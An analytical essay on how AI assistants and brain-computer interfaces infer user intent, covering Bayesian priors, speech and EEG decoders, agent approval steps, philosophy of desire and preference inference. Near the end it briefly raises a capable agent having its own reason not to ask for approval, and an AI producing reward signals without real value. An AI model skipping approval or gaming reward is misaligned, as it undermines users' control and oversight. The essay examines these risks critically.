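Suppose that Ruth gives her assistant silent instructions about pizza on late evenings. She has told it to order one 20 times for every time she has told it to skip one. Tonight her brain signal fits "skip the pizza" (request *A*) three times as well as "order the pizza" (request *B*). Bayes' rule in odds form multiplies the odds from the context by the odds from the signal *s*:

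*P*(*B* | *s*) / *P*(*A* | *s*) = [*P*(*B*) / *P*(*A*)] × [*P*(*s* | *B*) / *P*(*s* | *A*)] = 20 × 1/3 ≈ 6.7

Odds of 20 to 3 are a probability of 20/23, so the system outputs "order the pizza" with about 87% confidence, even though her brain activity that evening pointed to "skip".

The arithmetic is correct. If both figures are right, Ruth will mean "order" on 87% of the evenings when her signal looks like this. If the signal indicates the correct request three times out of four, a system that followed the signal alone would be right on 75% of evenings. Adding the prior makes it output "order" every time, so it is right on 20 evenings out of 21, or 95%, and would be just as accurate if Ruth weren't wearing the headset. But its errors all fall on the evenings when she wants to skip, and it gets every one of those wrong.

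For the system to be 90% confident that she wants to skip, her signal would have to favour that request by 180 to 1. This is especially a problem for disowned desires. When Ruth first resolves to stop eating late, her history consists mostly of the orders she now wants to avoid, so the prior makes the assistant less likely to detect her resolution just when she needs it to.

The example also leaves out a third possibility, that Ruth isn't asking for anything. A system that only compares possible requests will still find one that fits best.

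### Errors that read like normal sentences

Speech implants do a similar calculation for whole sentences. Cinà (2026), in *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring*, sets out the formula for a decoder trained on the man with ALS from the home-use study. The software first scores each candidate sentence *h*:

score(*h*) = *λa*(*h*) + *g*(*h*)

Here *a*(*h*) measures how well the sentence fits the brain recording, and *g*(*h*) measures how common its word sequences are. These scores are normally logarithms of probabilities, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The published system sets the weight *λ* to 0.3, which reduces the influence of the brain recording. A larger language model then rescores the 100 best candidates, and a second weight, *α*, determines how much its score counts relative to the first model's.

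In a test on 978 sentences from a public set of the man's recordings, the first stage alone got 8.1% of words wrong. Two ordinary language models each lowered this to 7.8%. Jev, a commercial model trained to choose between options, lowered it to 7.5%, or 6.9% after Cinà retuned the weights. The gains are small because the implant's signal is strong and the first stage already uses some knowledge of English.

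For 11% of the sentences in the full set, the list did not contain what the man had tried to say, so any choice was wrong. When Jev overrode the decoder's first choice, it picked the true sentence only 27% of the time, though many of the first choices it replaced were also wrong. Jev's instructions were to pick the "most fluent, natural English sentence". Cinà acknowledges that this could favour fluency over correctness, but when the true sentence and the most fluent one differed, Jev picked the true one more often.

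Removing the language model produces a different kind of error. Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) built an implant decoder without one, described in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*. It got 23.8% of characters wrong, mainly because it misplaced the breaks between words. Any reader can see that such text is broken, but the home-use system's sentence about making a video game for killer whales was grammatical, so only the user could detect the error, by comparing the sentence with what they meant.

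When the brain signals are weaker, the language model may supply nearly all of the text. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) examined models that supposedly turn EEG into text. Researchers had often tested them with "teacher forcing", in which the software supplies the correct previous words each time the model predicts the next one. A language model can predict a likely word after "the US president" without any brain data. Teacher forcing at least tripled the scores, and models trained on random input did about as well as models trained on EEG.

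Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Escaping the BLEU Trap* on GLIM, a newer model that works without teacher forcing. When they replaced the EEG with pure noise, GLIM still wrote fluent sentences, many of them beginning "He was". Their own system, SemKey, first uses the EEG to estimate features such as the sentence's topic and length, then makes the language model draw on the EEG for every word. SemKey produced gibberish when given noise. With real EEG from people reading, its output was closer in meaning to the right sentence than to any of 23 others in 16% of cases, compared with 11% for GLIM and 4% by chance.

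When the input is noise, gibberish is the safer output because it gives an agent no plausible request to carry out. SemKey's results also show that EEG contains some information about the sentence, though far too little for dictation. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) reports control tests in which its improvement depended on the EEG, not just the language model. *EEGHyena2* (2026) suggests using language models as "adjudicators rather than generators". The EEG decoder proposes a limited set of words, the language model chooses among them, and researchers can inspect each choice.

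### Conduit's map

Bashkansky compares noisy thoughts to GPS in a city, with the language model as the map and the context as the planned route. The model and context together narrow down what the signal could mean.

A prior helps with routine requests. If Bashkansky has been looking at a plot for ten seconds and the signal suggests something about labels, she is likely to want one of only a few things. Even a rough signal might be enough to choose the right request, provided she wants something done.

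The comparison with a street map is weaker for unusual requests. The map includes quiet roads as well as busy ones, and it mainly rules out places where a car could hardly be, such as the inside of a building. A language model assigns rare requests a lower probability even when they are possible. Ruth has every right to make the request "Skip the pizza," but her history makes it look like a measurement error.

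GPS navigation can also lag behind a change of mind. When a driver leaves the planned route, the software may show the car on the old road for a few seconds, until new readings provide enough evidence for the new one. The table applies this to Ruth's pizza, assuming that the readings are independent and that each favours "skip" by 3 to 1.

| Readings in favour of "skip" | Combined odds, "skip" to "order" | Probability of "skip" |
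|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 20 | 13% |
| 2 | 9 to 20 | 31% |
| 3 | 27 to 20 | 57% |
| 4 | 81 to 20 | 80% |
| 5 | 243 to 20 | 92% |

Three readings are enough to change the output, but Ruth may think "skip the pizza" only once, and an assistant that acts on the first reading will have already placed the order. The readings probably aren't independent either, since whatever distorted the first may still be there a second later. Auto-send also removes the user's chance to check the output, as a driver can check a map by looking out of the window.

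### Copilots for cursors and robotic arms

AI can fill in movements as well as words. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a test of AI "copilots" in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the test. Four people wore EEG caps, three without impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. In one task, they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table.

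A neural network extracted features from the EEG, and a Kalman filter, which estimates movement from noisy measurements, turned them into a direction. The copilot then adjusted the movement. Team member Sangjoon Lee said the copilot inferred the user's intent from the decoder's output, earlier movements, how the task worked and information such as a video feed of the arm (quoted in Hart, 2025, *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*).

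All four participants finished both tasks significantly faster with the copilot. Their cursor target hit rate rose 2.1-fold for the participants without impairments and 3.9-fold for the paralysed man, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He could not complete the arm task using the EEG decoder alone, but with the copilot he succeeded 93% of the time and moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes.

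The copilot could help this much partly because the user's goal was always one of a few known targets. Eduardo Fernández, a neuroengineer commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), explains that people's movements are fairly predictable once their goal is known, so the hard part is identifying it. He thinks the method helps without taking control from the user, but he notes that only one participant was paralysed and the tasks did not imitate daily life. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists unknown targets as a problem for future research.

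In Bayesian terms, the prior covered a short list of targets and gave almost no weight to anything else. That is reasonable when the experimenter has chosen the targets, but at a kitchen table, a user might reach towards a cup to push it away, or stop halfway because the phone rings. A copilot that assumes people reach for cups in order to drink would then help carry out an action the user didn't intend.

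A user can also choose the goal explicitly and leave only the movement to the AI. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people look at an object to select it and imagine a movement to choose an action, such as "Place" or "Use". The robot then works out how to move. Eighteen healthy participants used the system for drinking, opening a drawer and operating an oven, and rated its usability as good. The system still has to distinguish a deliberate look from an idle one, but if the robot takes a clumsy path, it is still working toward a goal the user chose.

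### Replies drafted by Grok

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and can't speak. The implant lets him control a cursor, and he uses Musk's chatbot Grok to help write replies. Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* quotes a post in which Smith said he was "typing this straight from my brain". Smith later told MIT Technology Review that he had asked Grok to turn his text into full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

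Sometimes Grok also supplied the idea. When a friend asked what to get for a girlfriend who loves horses, Bradford Smith picked a suggested reply that recommended a bouquet of carrots. He told the magazine it was a "creative and funny idea". He can have his words read aloud in an AI copy of the voice he had before ALS, so people may hear a chatbot's joke in what sounds like his own voice.

This is much less worrying than auto-send, because Bradford Smith saw the suggestions and chose one. Selecting the carrots was fully a command, even though he hadn't thought of them. But writing his own reply with a cursor takes far more effort than selecting a suggestion, so he might accept one that is only roughly what he wanted to say, and his friends can't tell which replies those are. Tangermann also points out that Musk controls Neuralink, Grok and the site where the replies appear, which raises the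 question of whether Musk could influence what Bradford Smith says.

### Trading agency for speed

Matt Angle, the chief executive of the implant company Paradromics, told Scientific American that AI gives BCI users an "interesting dial" for trading agency against speed. The dial runs from the user spelling out every letter to the AI producing a whole reply or action from a small signal. Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, described a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy to MIT Technology Review.

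Cinà's second weight, *α*, is a setting of this kind, but it controls how much the language model counts, not how fast the user can speak. At the published setting of *λ*, the best *α* was 0.30 or 0.45 for the ordinary language models and 0.90 for Jev. Jev received the candidates in the decoder's order, so its choice still partly reflected the brain signal. The software selected these values to minimise word errors on a separate set of sentences. The procedure does not measure whether the speaker would prefer a halting sentence of their own to a smooth one that is slightly wrong.

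Angle wonders whether people who give up some control will feel that an action is not theirs, or will "begin to feel that that was what they wanted in the first place". There is little direct evidence from BCI users. The closest evidence comes from the man with the forearm stimulator, who was not always sure whether he had caused a movement. If people can be unsure whether they closed their own hand, they may also be unsure whether a sentence was theirs, especially if it is close to what they had in mind.

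A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could occasionally show users a completion that ranked low based on their brain signal, then record whether they corrected it and whether they later remembered it as their own. Corrections would need to be easy, because otherwise a user might accept a wrong sentence to save effort.

Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke, thinks a chatbot that handles everything a person says would strongly influence what they say. She expects its design and biases to shape how they think as well, because people come to identify with what they express. This is plausible, but Bradford Smith's case can't test it, since nobody knows what he would have written without Grok.

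The prior itself can drift in a simpler way, without any change in the user. Suppose Ruth's assistant outputs "order" on each of the next 21 late evenings, including one when she meant "skip", and she doesn't correct the mistake. If the software adds its own outputs to her history, the odds in favour of ordering rise from 20 to 1 to 41 to 1. The next time she wants to skip, her brain signal has to be about twice as strong to change the output.

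### When the completed thought goes to an agent

Consumer AI agents can already do much more than write replies. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan. Dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that can work without being prompted each time. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on the access a user gives them. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) adds that they will soon have their own email addresses.

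Dots also act on incomplete requests. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks whether the shop will match the price. It starts a refund request only after the user approves. US users also approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet.

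Connecting a thought decoder to such an agent would combine two guesses, as in Bashkansky's coffee break, and either could be wrong. If the decoder is right 87% of the time and the agent correctly interprets 90% of correctly decoded requests, the user gets what they wanted about 78% of the time (0.87 × 0.90).

The agent is also unlikely to catch the decoder's mistakes, because both rely on the same context. If the decoder produced "orter pisa skip", the agent would probably ask what Ruth meant. But Ruth orders a pizza most nights, so if the prior turns an unclear signal into "Order the usual pizza" at ten in the evening, the agent receives exactly the request it would expect and has no reason to ask.

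An approval step would let Ruth cancel a pizza order before paying for it, but an email is harder to undo. Suppose Ruth is replying to her manager and her signal weakly favours "I can't take this on". If she has agreed to nearly every earlier request, the decoder may produce "I'm happy to take this on", and her manager would have no reason to doubt it.

Part of the problem is that a sentence doesn't show how the decoder arrived at it. Jev returns a probability for every candidate, and a decoder could pass these probabilities to the agent. It could also report the evidence from the brain separately from the prior. In Ruth's case, the agent would then receive "order the pizza" with 87% confidence and a warning that the brain signal had favoured "skip" by 3 to 1.

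## Should an AI serve a desire the user has not expressed?

An uncertainty estimate from the decoder would help when Ruth has asked for something and the signal is unclear, but it would not help the assistant decide what to do about a wish she has never expressed. Even a perfect reading of her mind would not settle that question, as film-makers and writers have shown by imagining mind-reading machines.

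### Three machines that grant wishes

In *Forbidden Planet* (1956), an extinct people called the Krell built a machine that turned thoughts into physical things. It also gave form to their subconscious hatred, which they had overlooked, and they wiped themselves out in a single night. Long afterwards, a human scientist's mind becomes connected to the machine, and he unknowingly creates an invisible monster that kills people he resents.

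Andrei Tarkovsky's *Stalker* (1979) is about a room that grants visitors their innermost wish, regardless of what they ask for. A guide nicknamed Porcupine went in after his brother's death. One of the characters works out that Porcupine must have asked for his brother back. The room made him rich instead, and he hanged himself.

*Positive Feedback Only*, a short story posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, is about a superintelligence that aliens built to give thinking beings what they want. It infers their wishes from what they imagine, which works for the aliens because they rarely imagine in detail anything they don't want. After it encounters humanity, a researcher spends an afternoon imagining the rejection of her grant application, and the rejection arrives the following Monday. A driver imagines swerving into the oncoming lane, and the car behind him swerves. Nobody can explain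 the mistake to the system, because it treats the explanation as another wish.

The Krell's machine and Tarkovsky's room both respond to real desires, so more accurate sensors would not make them safer. The scientist rejects his subconscious desire once he learns about it. Porcupine may have known that he loved money and been ashamed of it, or he may have found out only when the room made him rich. Either way, the room satisfied his strongest desire and he couldn't live with the result. The superintelligence makes a more basic mistake, because many of the thoughts it acts on involve no desire.

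### Does imagining something mean wanting it?

Psychologists have good evidence that people often imagine things they don't want. Radomsky, Alcolado and colleagues (2014) interviewed 777 university students at 15 sites in 13 countries for *Part 1—you can run but you can’t hide*, and 93.6% reported at least one unwanted, intrusive thought, image or impulse in the previous three months. Examples in Live Science's *Most People Have Unwanted, Worrying Thoughts* include an image of one's house on fire and a sudden urge to hurt someone. Researchers distinguish such thoughts from ordinary worries, so the figure doesn't cover people like the researcher in the story, who was dreading a rejection.

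If an always-on assistant had a million users like these students and mistook one in 10,000 of their intrusive thoughts for a request, it would act on more than 90 of those thoughts every three months. The number could be much higher, because the percentage counts people who had at least one such thought and doesn't measure how many each person had.

The most common intrusions were doubts, and the least common were repugnant thoughts, such as sexual or blasphemous ones. An assistant might respond usefully to a doubt. Someone who keeps wondering whether they locked the front door may be glad if the assistant checks, although they don't want it unlocked. The assistant can tell from the thought what concerns the person, but it has to work out separately what they would like done.

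Most people who think of jumping off a metro platform dismiss the idea as strange or silly, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may worry that it means they are suicidal. Adam Radomsky said in a statement quoted by HuffPost (2014) that the problem is not such thoughts but "what you make of those thoughts". A machine that mistook the thought for a wish would make much the same error, and might act on it.

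The strength of a thought is also a poor guide to what a person wants. In *Intrusive Thoughts in Clinical Disorders*, the psychologist David Clark describes an unwanted impulse that came to him as he ran across a bridge with an unusually low guardrail. He had been enjoying the run. The impulse grew stronger the more he thought about whether he might lose control, and it left him as soon as he was off the bridge. A decoder that looked for strong, sustained signals might therefore detect such a thought most clearly when the person was most worried by it.

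### Wanting, planning and wanting to want

Many thoughts involve a desire, but a desire isn't an intention. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that he can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, even if he knows he can't do both. He would be irrational if he intended to do both. People use intentions to coordinate what they do over time and with each other, so their intentions, unlike their desires, need to be compatible with one another and with what they believe. An assistant that treated all of Bratman's desires as intentions might book a basketball court and then cancel the booking to protect his writing time.

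Even trying to do something doesn't always mean intending to do it. Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and aiming at a target in each. He knows that the games will shut down if he is about to hit both targets, but aiming at both still improves his chances of hitting one. Aiming at both is therefore sensible, although intending to hit both would not be. Since his attitude to each target is the same, Bratman concludes that he doesn't intend to hit either one in particular, even though he is trying to hit each.

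On a busy night, Ruth might similarly start orders at two restaurants to see which can deliver sooner. An assistant that detected both attempts and completed both orders would leave her with two dinners.

Philosophers disagree about whether intentions are a separate kind of mental state. Sinhababu argues in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013) that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. If he is right, a decoder may have no distinct signal of intention to look for. It would have to work out which of Ruth's desires was going to guide her actions.

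Bratman's distinction explains why Ruth's craving for a late pizza isn't a plan to order one, but not why she would object to an assistant that satisfied it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar conflict in 1971. His unwilling addict wants to take a drug and also wants not to take it. He also wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this desire about his other desires a second-order volition. He contrasts the unwilling addict with a "wanton", who may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them wins.

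A decoder that detected only the craving could not tell these two people apart. If an assistant then supplied the drug, it would strengthen a desire the unwilling addict is fighting.

Critics object that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and ask why it should have special authority. Suppose Ruth resolved to stop eating late because a colleague mocked her weight. On reflection, she might prefer to give up the resolution rather than the craving. People whose parents taught them to be ashamed of a harmless wish may disown it for equally bad reasons.

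Frankfurt also has an example, which the philosopher Greenspan discusses, that comes close to a subconscious desire. In this case of "dormant addiction", a man doesn't know that he is addicted to a drug. He takes it for his own reasons, though the addiction would have made him take it anyway. A decoder could correctly detect the addiction, but reporting it as his reason for taking the drug would be wrong.

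### Six things an AI could aim to follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI could be aligned with. The table applies them to an evening when Ruth craves pizza, has resolved not to eat late and has said nothing to her assistant.

| What the AI follows | What it would do for Ruth | One of Gabriel's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Nothing | Following instructions literally can produce results nobody wants |
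| Expressed intentions: what she means by what she says | Nothing | Intentions can be misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour suggests she prefers | Order the pizza, as she usually has | People choose things that harm them, for example because of addiction |
| Informed preferences: what she would want if she were rational and informed | Probably nothing | A rational, informed person can still want to cause harm |
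| Interests: what is best for her, objectively speaking | Nothing, or order food if she has missed dinner | Something can be in her interest without being right |
| Values: what is morally right, as she or her society defines it | Probably respect her resolution | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

An AI that follows instructions or expressed intentions leaves Ruth alone because she hasn't expressed anything. Gabriel thinks these targets are not enough for a powerful AI, which may work too fast for anyone to direct it continuously. He also cites Bratman's point that people usually leave details of their plans to fill in later, so even a clear intention may leave the AI with choices to make. Gabriel leans towards values as the target because they can combine the others. For instance, an AI could follow people's directions except where this would harm someone else.

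*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences can be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". Revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, can have these faults, and brain data would correct none of them even though it is closer to the source. If Ruth craves a dish without knowing that it contains something she is allergic to, her craving is misinformed whether the assistant infers it from a click or from an electrode.

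*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes where they agree. This resembles acting on informed preferences, but applies to humanity as a whole. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request without helping him, so Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B.

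Yudkowsky suggested that the AI might work from a complete readout of a person's brain, and he considered a case much like *Forbidden Planet*. Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky does not think murdering Steve would count as helping Fred. He would say the same if Fred had decided to murder Steve, provided the AI could predict that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the decision. The brain readout would help the AI judge a desire by the kind of person Fred wants to be, as well as by how strongly he feels it.

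Such predictions become riskier the further they depart from what a person now believes. Yudkowsky calls this "distance" and measures it by how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today. Fred's predicted wish for box B is a short distance away, since he would agree as soon as he looked inside. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful friend should not go beyond what the other person would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for someone else's good. He also wants the AI to require much stronger evidence to do something new than to hold back from something people would regret.

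Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves that target for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident they can align it. The rule for friends is a better guide for an assistant that orders food, but what a person would agree to can change within a day. Ruth might readily agree at ten at night to a pizza she would have refused at noon.

### The case for acting on what people leave unsaid

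An assistant that acted only on spoken requests would also misunderstand people. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, concludes that people find it hard to express their values, goals and preferences. It found no research that explicitly tried to help them do this better. Fred asks for the wrong box because he lacks a fact, but other people ask for the wrong thing because they can't find the words or want to be polite. If Ruth tells her manager that she is happy to take on more work, her brain activity might reveal a reluctance worth knowing about.

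People may also ask for too little. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that a person who has had a life of misfortune may accept deprivation more easily than someone with better luck. An assistant that waited for such a person to ask might never offer things they would be glad to have. People who find every request exhausting, including many users of speech implants, might also put up with discomfort that a considerate helper would notice.

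The strongest reason to use brain data is that AI systems will guess what users want with or without it. On the evening when Ruth wanted to skip her usual pizza, her brain signal was the only evidence of the change. Second-order desires, such as wanting to resist a craving, depend on the brain as much as cravings do. A decoder that could detect Ruth's resolution or regret might protect her from her craving better than an assistant that only saw her past orders.

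This is a good case for using brain data to interpret a request or to notice that a guess is wrong. It is a weaker case for acting without a request, because Fred had already asked for a box and the helper only had to correct his mistake about which one. Nobody has yet shown that a decoder can reliably detect regret or a resolution, and responses to food or faces are probably easier to detect. A system might therefore learn about Ruth's cravings long before it learned which of them she rejects.

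The user may also not have decided what they want yet. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people partly construct their preferences, so there isn't always a fixed preference to discover. Ruth may feel some hunger, some guilt and some curiosity about a new restaurant, and decide what she wants only when someone asks. A decoder that read her brain before then would have to finish the decision for her.

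### Could brain data teach an AI what people value?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed using brain data for value learning, which means teaching an AI what people value so that it can act on those values in general. Developers often train models on simple ratings, such as which of two answers a person prefers. Brain data might add separate signals for approval, disgust, amusement and boredom, which people would find tedious to report one by one.

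The blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, describes an AI that would show a person several possible outcomes, use a brain-computer interface to record how desirable the person found each one, and look for ways to bring about those rated highest. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports related ideas from a two-hour meeting of 16 researchers and specialists, including searching a huge collection of brain recordings for patterns that correspond to human values and having an AI test people's reactions to hypothetical actions. In a quick ranking, the participants thought that the approaches most likely to help would also be the least feasible and take the longest.

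The aliens' superintelligence also relied on people's reactions to imagined events, and the evidence on intrusive thoughts suggests how that might go wrong. A person may react strongly to an imagined fire because it frightens them.

niplav doubts that the brain stores people's ultimate goals separately from their habits and their plans for reaching those goals, which would leave the AI with no list of values to copy. He also argues that BCIs mostly make existing kinds of interaction faster. A person with a keyboard can already rate outcomes or inspect an AI's plans. If a BCI made people twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage would disappear as soon as the AI became twice as capable. Writing the piece still made niplav somewhat more optimistic about the approach, although he thinks that other kinds of safety research are more promising.

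An AI could also learn to produce the brain signal without producing anything the person values. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin considers this problem for the brain's reward function, the innate tendency to treat some experiences as good or bad when learning from them. As a basic test for any target, he proposes that a life that scores highly on it should be good for the person living it.

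Reward is a fairly good but imperfect measure of how good a person's life is. Food and some kinds of social contact are rewarding, and some researchers think progress in learning is too. If social rewards depend on real friendships, a life with a lot of reward would contain many of the things philosophers think make a life good. But the brain generates its own reward signals, so stimulating it directly might produce a lot of reward for someone who had no friends and was learning nothing. Butlin adds that people seem to learn what is valuable through several systems. If these use different reward functions, there is no single one for an AI to follow.

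Reward signals also don't reflect many of the decisions people have made for themselves. Someone who has never taken heroin may be determined not to try it, even though the drug would probably produce an intense reward signal. An AI that learned only from that person's reward system would miss this determination.

An AI that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to accept correction, because it can learn from the correction. If brain data made the AI confident that it already knew, it would have less reason to listen when the person objected, which would be dangerous if the AI were wrong.

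### One behaviour, many preferences

These proposals assume that brain data can settle what behaviour leaves uncertain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour leaves a great deal uncertain. People make mistakes, so anyone who infers preferences from behaviour has to infer two things at once. One is a reward function *R*, which here means how much a person values each action in each situation. The other is a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. Together they produce the behaviour *π*:

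*p*(*R*) = *π*

The observer can see only *π*. For any reward function at all, there is some planner that would produce exactly the same behaviour.

Suppose Ruth blocks her food delivery app at noon, then unblocks it at ten and orders a pizza. At least five explanations fit what she did.

| What Ruth values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Not eating late | Well at noon, but a craving overpowers her at ten |
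| Eating pizza late | Well at ten, but at noon she gives in to pressure to diet |
| Blocking the app at noon and ordering at ten | Perfectly |
| The opposite of everything she does | She always picks what she values least |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine |

A helpful assistant would keep the app blocked if Ruth values not eating late, but it should let her order if she values the pizza and has been bullied into dieting. The assistant could not tell which is true from any record of her orders.

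The remaining explanations are absurd, but they fit Ruth's choice mathematically. Suppose that at ten o'clock she values ordering at 1 and skipping at 0. If she always picks the option with the higher value, she orders. She also orders if she values ordering at −1 and skipping at 0, and always picks the option with the lower value.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The absurd explanations are among the simplest, because a program can construct them directly from the behaviour. A realistic explanation needs far more detail, because it has to specify when Ruth's judgement fails and by how much. Reversing both the preferences and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's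 length, so choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish what people want from the opposite. These comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which any chosen explanation was short.

Watching Ruth for longer would not help, because the proof holds even if the AI can predict what a person would do in every situation. To infer what she wants, the AI also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake.

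People make such assumptions all the time, which is how they judge that a friend is acting against the friend's own wishes. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of them, and it would be unlikely to infer that Ruth values nothing or always does the reverse of what she wants. It would have more trouble inferring whether the craving or the diet was the mistake, because people disagree about that too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

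### What a perfect brain recording would leave open

A brain recording shows some of what happens between the situation and the behaviour, so it could rule out some explanations of that behaviour. If Ruth ordered pizza by fixed routine, the recording might show no sign that she weighed it against anything else. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong asks how much this kind of access could reveal.

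He compares three levels of knowledge. With "black-box" knowledge, an observer knows only what an agent does in each situation. With "white-box" knowledge, the observer can also follow every step inside the agent, but nothing is labelled. "Structured white-box" knowledge adds labels that show which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. Brain data could move an AI from the first level towards the second, but it doesn't include the labels, and several sets of labels may fit the same recording. One could even label almost the whole system as the part that selects actions, leaving hardly anything to call a preference.

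Suppose a perfect recording of Ruth's brain at ten o'clock showed one process that responded to the thought of pizza growing stronger, and another connected to her memory of the resolution fading. Then she placed the order. We would expect this recording if a craving had overpowered her real preference, but also if her real preference had finally overcome a diet she never wanted. The recording shows what happened in her brain, but not which process counts as her preference.

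Armstrong suggests narrowing down the labels with further assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs and that sudden changes in preferences often come with a personal crisis. These assumptions would exclude many silly labels, but they can also mislead. Ruth has craved late pizza for years and made her resolution last week, so an AI that assumed preferences change slowly might label the craving as her preference and the resolution as a passing idea.

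Readers of the post disagreed about whether the labels correspond to anything in the brain. One suggested that preferences might be an interpretation that onlookers add rather than part of the system. Another replied that the idea of a preference is useful for prediction. An observer who knows that each hockey team wants to score can predict what the teams will do when they switch ends after a break, while an observer who only memorised their movements has to start again. An AI might therefore discover for itself that people have goals. Armstrong accepts that this is possible and thinks researchers should test it. But that discovery would help less with Ruth's problem, since she has two goals and the assistant needs to know which to serve.

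The obvious way to find out is to ask Ruth. Her answer could be wrong, since, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, people's statements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. She might also answer differently at noon than at ten. But she has to live with the result, and most people would probably rather settle such conflicts themselves than leave them to a rule in a company's software. A decoded desire can give an assistant a reason to ask her what she wants, but it is seldom enough to justify acting before she answers.

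## When should an AI act, ask or do nothing, and how can the user confirm or cancel?

A sensible assistant would check with Ruth before acting on a decoded thought if a mistake would matter, such as when a stray signal could spend her money. Otherwise it would act without asking, because she would spend the evening answering questions if it asked about every thought. Asking protects her only if the device reads her answer correctly, so how she says yes or no matters as much as when the assistant asks.

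### A rule for acting or asking

Suppose a decoder reports that Ruth has given a command, and let *p* be the chance that she meant it. Acting brings a benefit *B* if she did and causes harm *H* if she didn't. Asking first costs *c*, which covers the time and the interruption. Assume for now that her answer is always reliable. On average, the options are worth

- acting: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*
- asking: *pB* − *c*
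- doing nothing: 0

Ruth gets the benefit of a real command whether the assistant acts or asks, so *B* cancels when we compare the two. Asking is better than acting when the expected harm from a mistake, (1 − *p*)*H*, is greater than the burden of the question, *c*. Asking is better than doing nothing when the expected benefit, *pB*, is greater than *c*. The table uses *c* = 0.1 and invented values for the rest.

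| Decoded command | *p* | *B* | *H* | Acting | Asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Act |
| Make a payment | 0.95 | 20 | 500 | −6 | 18.9 | Ask |
| Switch on a lamp, from a very faint signal | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | −0.90 | −0.05 | Do nothing |

The assistant should act without asking only if *p* is above 1 − *c*/*H*. This threshold is 90% for the lamp and 99.98% for the payment. No speech decoder is 99.98% accurate, even on sentences the user is prompted to say.

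The confidence a decoder reports may also be very different from *p* if the decoder only compares possible requests with one another. In the earlier example of an always-on headset, the user meant only 21% of the commands it detected when she gave ten an hour. Acting is then worth −0.58 even for the lamp, and asking is worth 0.11. Under the rule, the assistant would therefore ask each time, or about 45 times an hour, and 36 of those questions would concern commands she never gave. Asking can't make up for such frequent false detections, because repeated questions become more of a burden, and once *c* rises above 0.21, the assistant does better to ignore the signal altogether.

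### Why an uncertain assistant has a reason to wait

Designers can build this rule into a simple assistant. A more capable agent may decide for itself whether to ask, and it has a reason not to ask if needing approval only gets in the way of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied when an AI would have its own reason to let a person stop it.

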